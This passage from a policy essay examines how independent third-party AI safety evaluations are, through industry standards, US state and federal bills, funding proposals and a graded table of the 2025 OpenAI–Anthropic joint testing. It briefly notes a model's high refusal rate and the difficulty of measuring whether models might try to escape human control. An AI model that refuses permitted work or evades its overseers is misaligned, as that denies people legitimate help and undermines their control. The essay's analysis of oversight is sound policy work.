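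In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. She argues that companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strongest for broad claims about future behaviour. An evaluator can still check narrower claims, such as whether monitoring ran throughout a training run.

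The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators, including whether outsiders had reviewed a company's safety evaluations and tested its models before release. A panel of experts graded the companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose, but the panel took their descriptions largely on trust. The individual indicators are more useful here than the overall grade, which covers too many subjects to show much about independence. The institute's own position is also relevant, because it organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

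Other standards cover parts of the same ground:

- AEF-1 deals with the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff helped to write it, so evaluators have set terms for their own profession.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them. It leaves out auditing and regulatory compliance, where independence rules are usually strictest.
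- NAAIMES (2026), a network whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, has published best practice for third-party evaluators, whom it considers crucial to trusted use of advanced AI.

A company can cite any of these standards without fully meeting it, so it helps to know who checked compliance and whether that person could have announced a failure.

### Audit rules in law

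The White House Accord promises "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but lets the companies decide what "independent" means. NPR reported that evaluators face an imbalance of power without uniform rules. A law could correct this by specifying who may audit, who pays and what the public sees.

Financial auditing has specific independence rules that are much more settled than those for AI. In the United States, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The company pays the auditor, but a committee of directors independent of management does the hiring, and the auditor's opinion goes to shareholders.

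AB 1405, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. The public could have reported misconduct, and auditors could not have stopped their employees from giving information to the state. The audit report would have gone to the audited company, so the public would not have learned the auditor's findings from enrolment alone.

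SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. The original bill made certification voluntary but offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general would have considered an organisation's independence from the AI industry before approving it. But if developers could choose between several certifiers, a lenient one would attract more business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat, and the legal protection would make its certificate even more valuable.

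Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than either bill by requiring outside audits of the largest developers. This requirement ensures that an audit happens, but the company still controls it if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what to publish. The clauses covering those three points are the ones to read first in any such law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap, because it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining "appropriate".

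The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed it in September. Anthropic drafted its own variant. After it leaked, thezvi considered it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would override much state law. Both companies have therefore tried to influence the rules for their own evaluators.

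Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by late November 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Payment is the easiest part of independence to fix without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first share. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company. However, the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

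Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the outsiders concerned and a duty to fix faults. That duty would make independence harder to protect, because evaluators will face much more pressure if their reports can stop a launch than if companies can ignore them.

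### The 2025 exercise under these tests

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint tests before most of these standards existed, so a poor result partly reflects requirements that nobody had yet thought of. In the table, "yes" always favours independence.

| Kind of independence | Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Could each company release models without the other's consent? | Yes | OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out |
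| Decision | Did a finding delay a release? | No | Every tested model was already on sale |
| Decision | Did a contract protect each side's access? | Cannot be known from outside | The companies have not published their terms |
| Judgement | Did each publish something that hurt the other? | Yes | Anthropic reported dangerous help from GPT-4.1; OpenAI reported Claude's high refusal rate |
| Judgement | Did an outside referee check the tests and scores? | No | Each company did its own scoring |
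| Judgement | Were the testers free of shares in the other company and job talks with it? | Cannot be known from outside | Neither report included a conflict statement of the kind METR now publishes |
| Publication | Could each publish without the other's approval? | Cannot be known from outside | The companies exchanged results first but have not published the terms |
| Publication | Did they publish a fixed test plan in advance? | No | The public learned of the exercise from the reports |
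| Publication | Can outsiders confirm which model versions took the tests? | No | The testers had API access with some outer safety filters relaxed, but no attestation |

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 is good evidence of decision independence, because the company had no reason to ask Anthropic's permission and evidently didn't wait for the reports. The critical findings are weaker evidence of judgement independence, because both companies had newer models by the time they published.

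OpenAI and Anthropic could still answer the three open questions by publishing the 2025 terms and asking the testers to declare any interests they had at the time. The "no" answers can't be changed for that exercise, but most would be easy to change in another one. A hashed plan takes minutes to publish once somebody has written it, and a referee would need only a few weeks. Testing an unreleased model early enough to delay its launch would be much harder.
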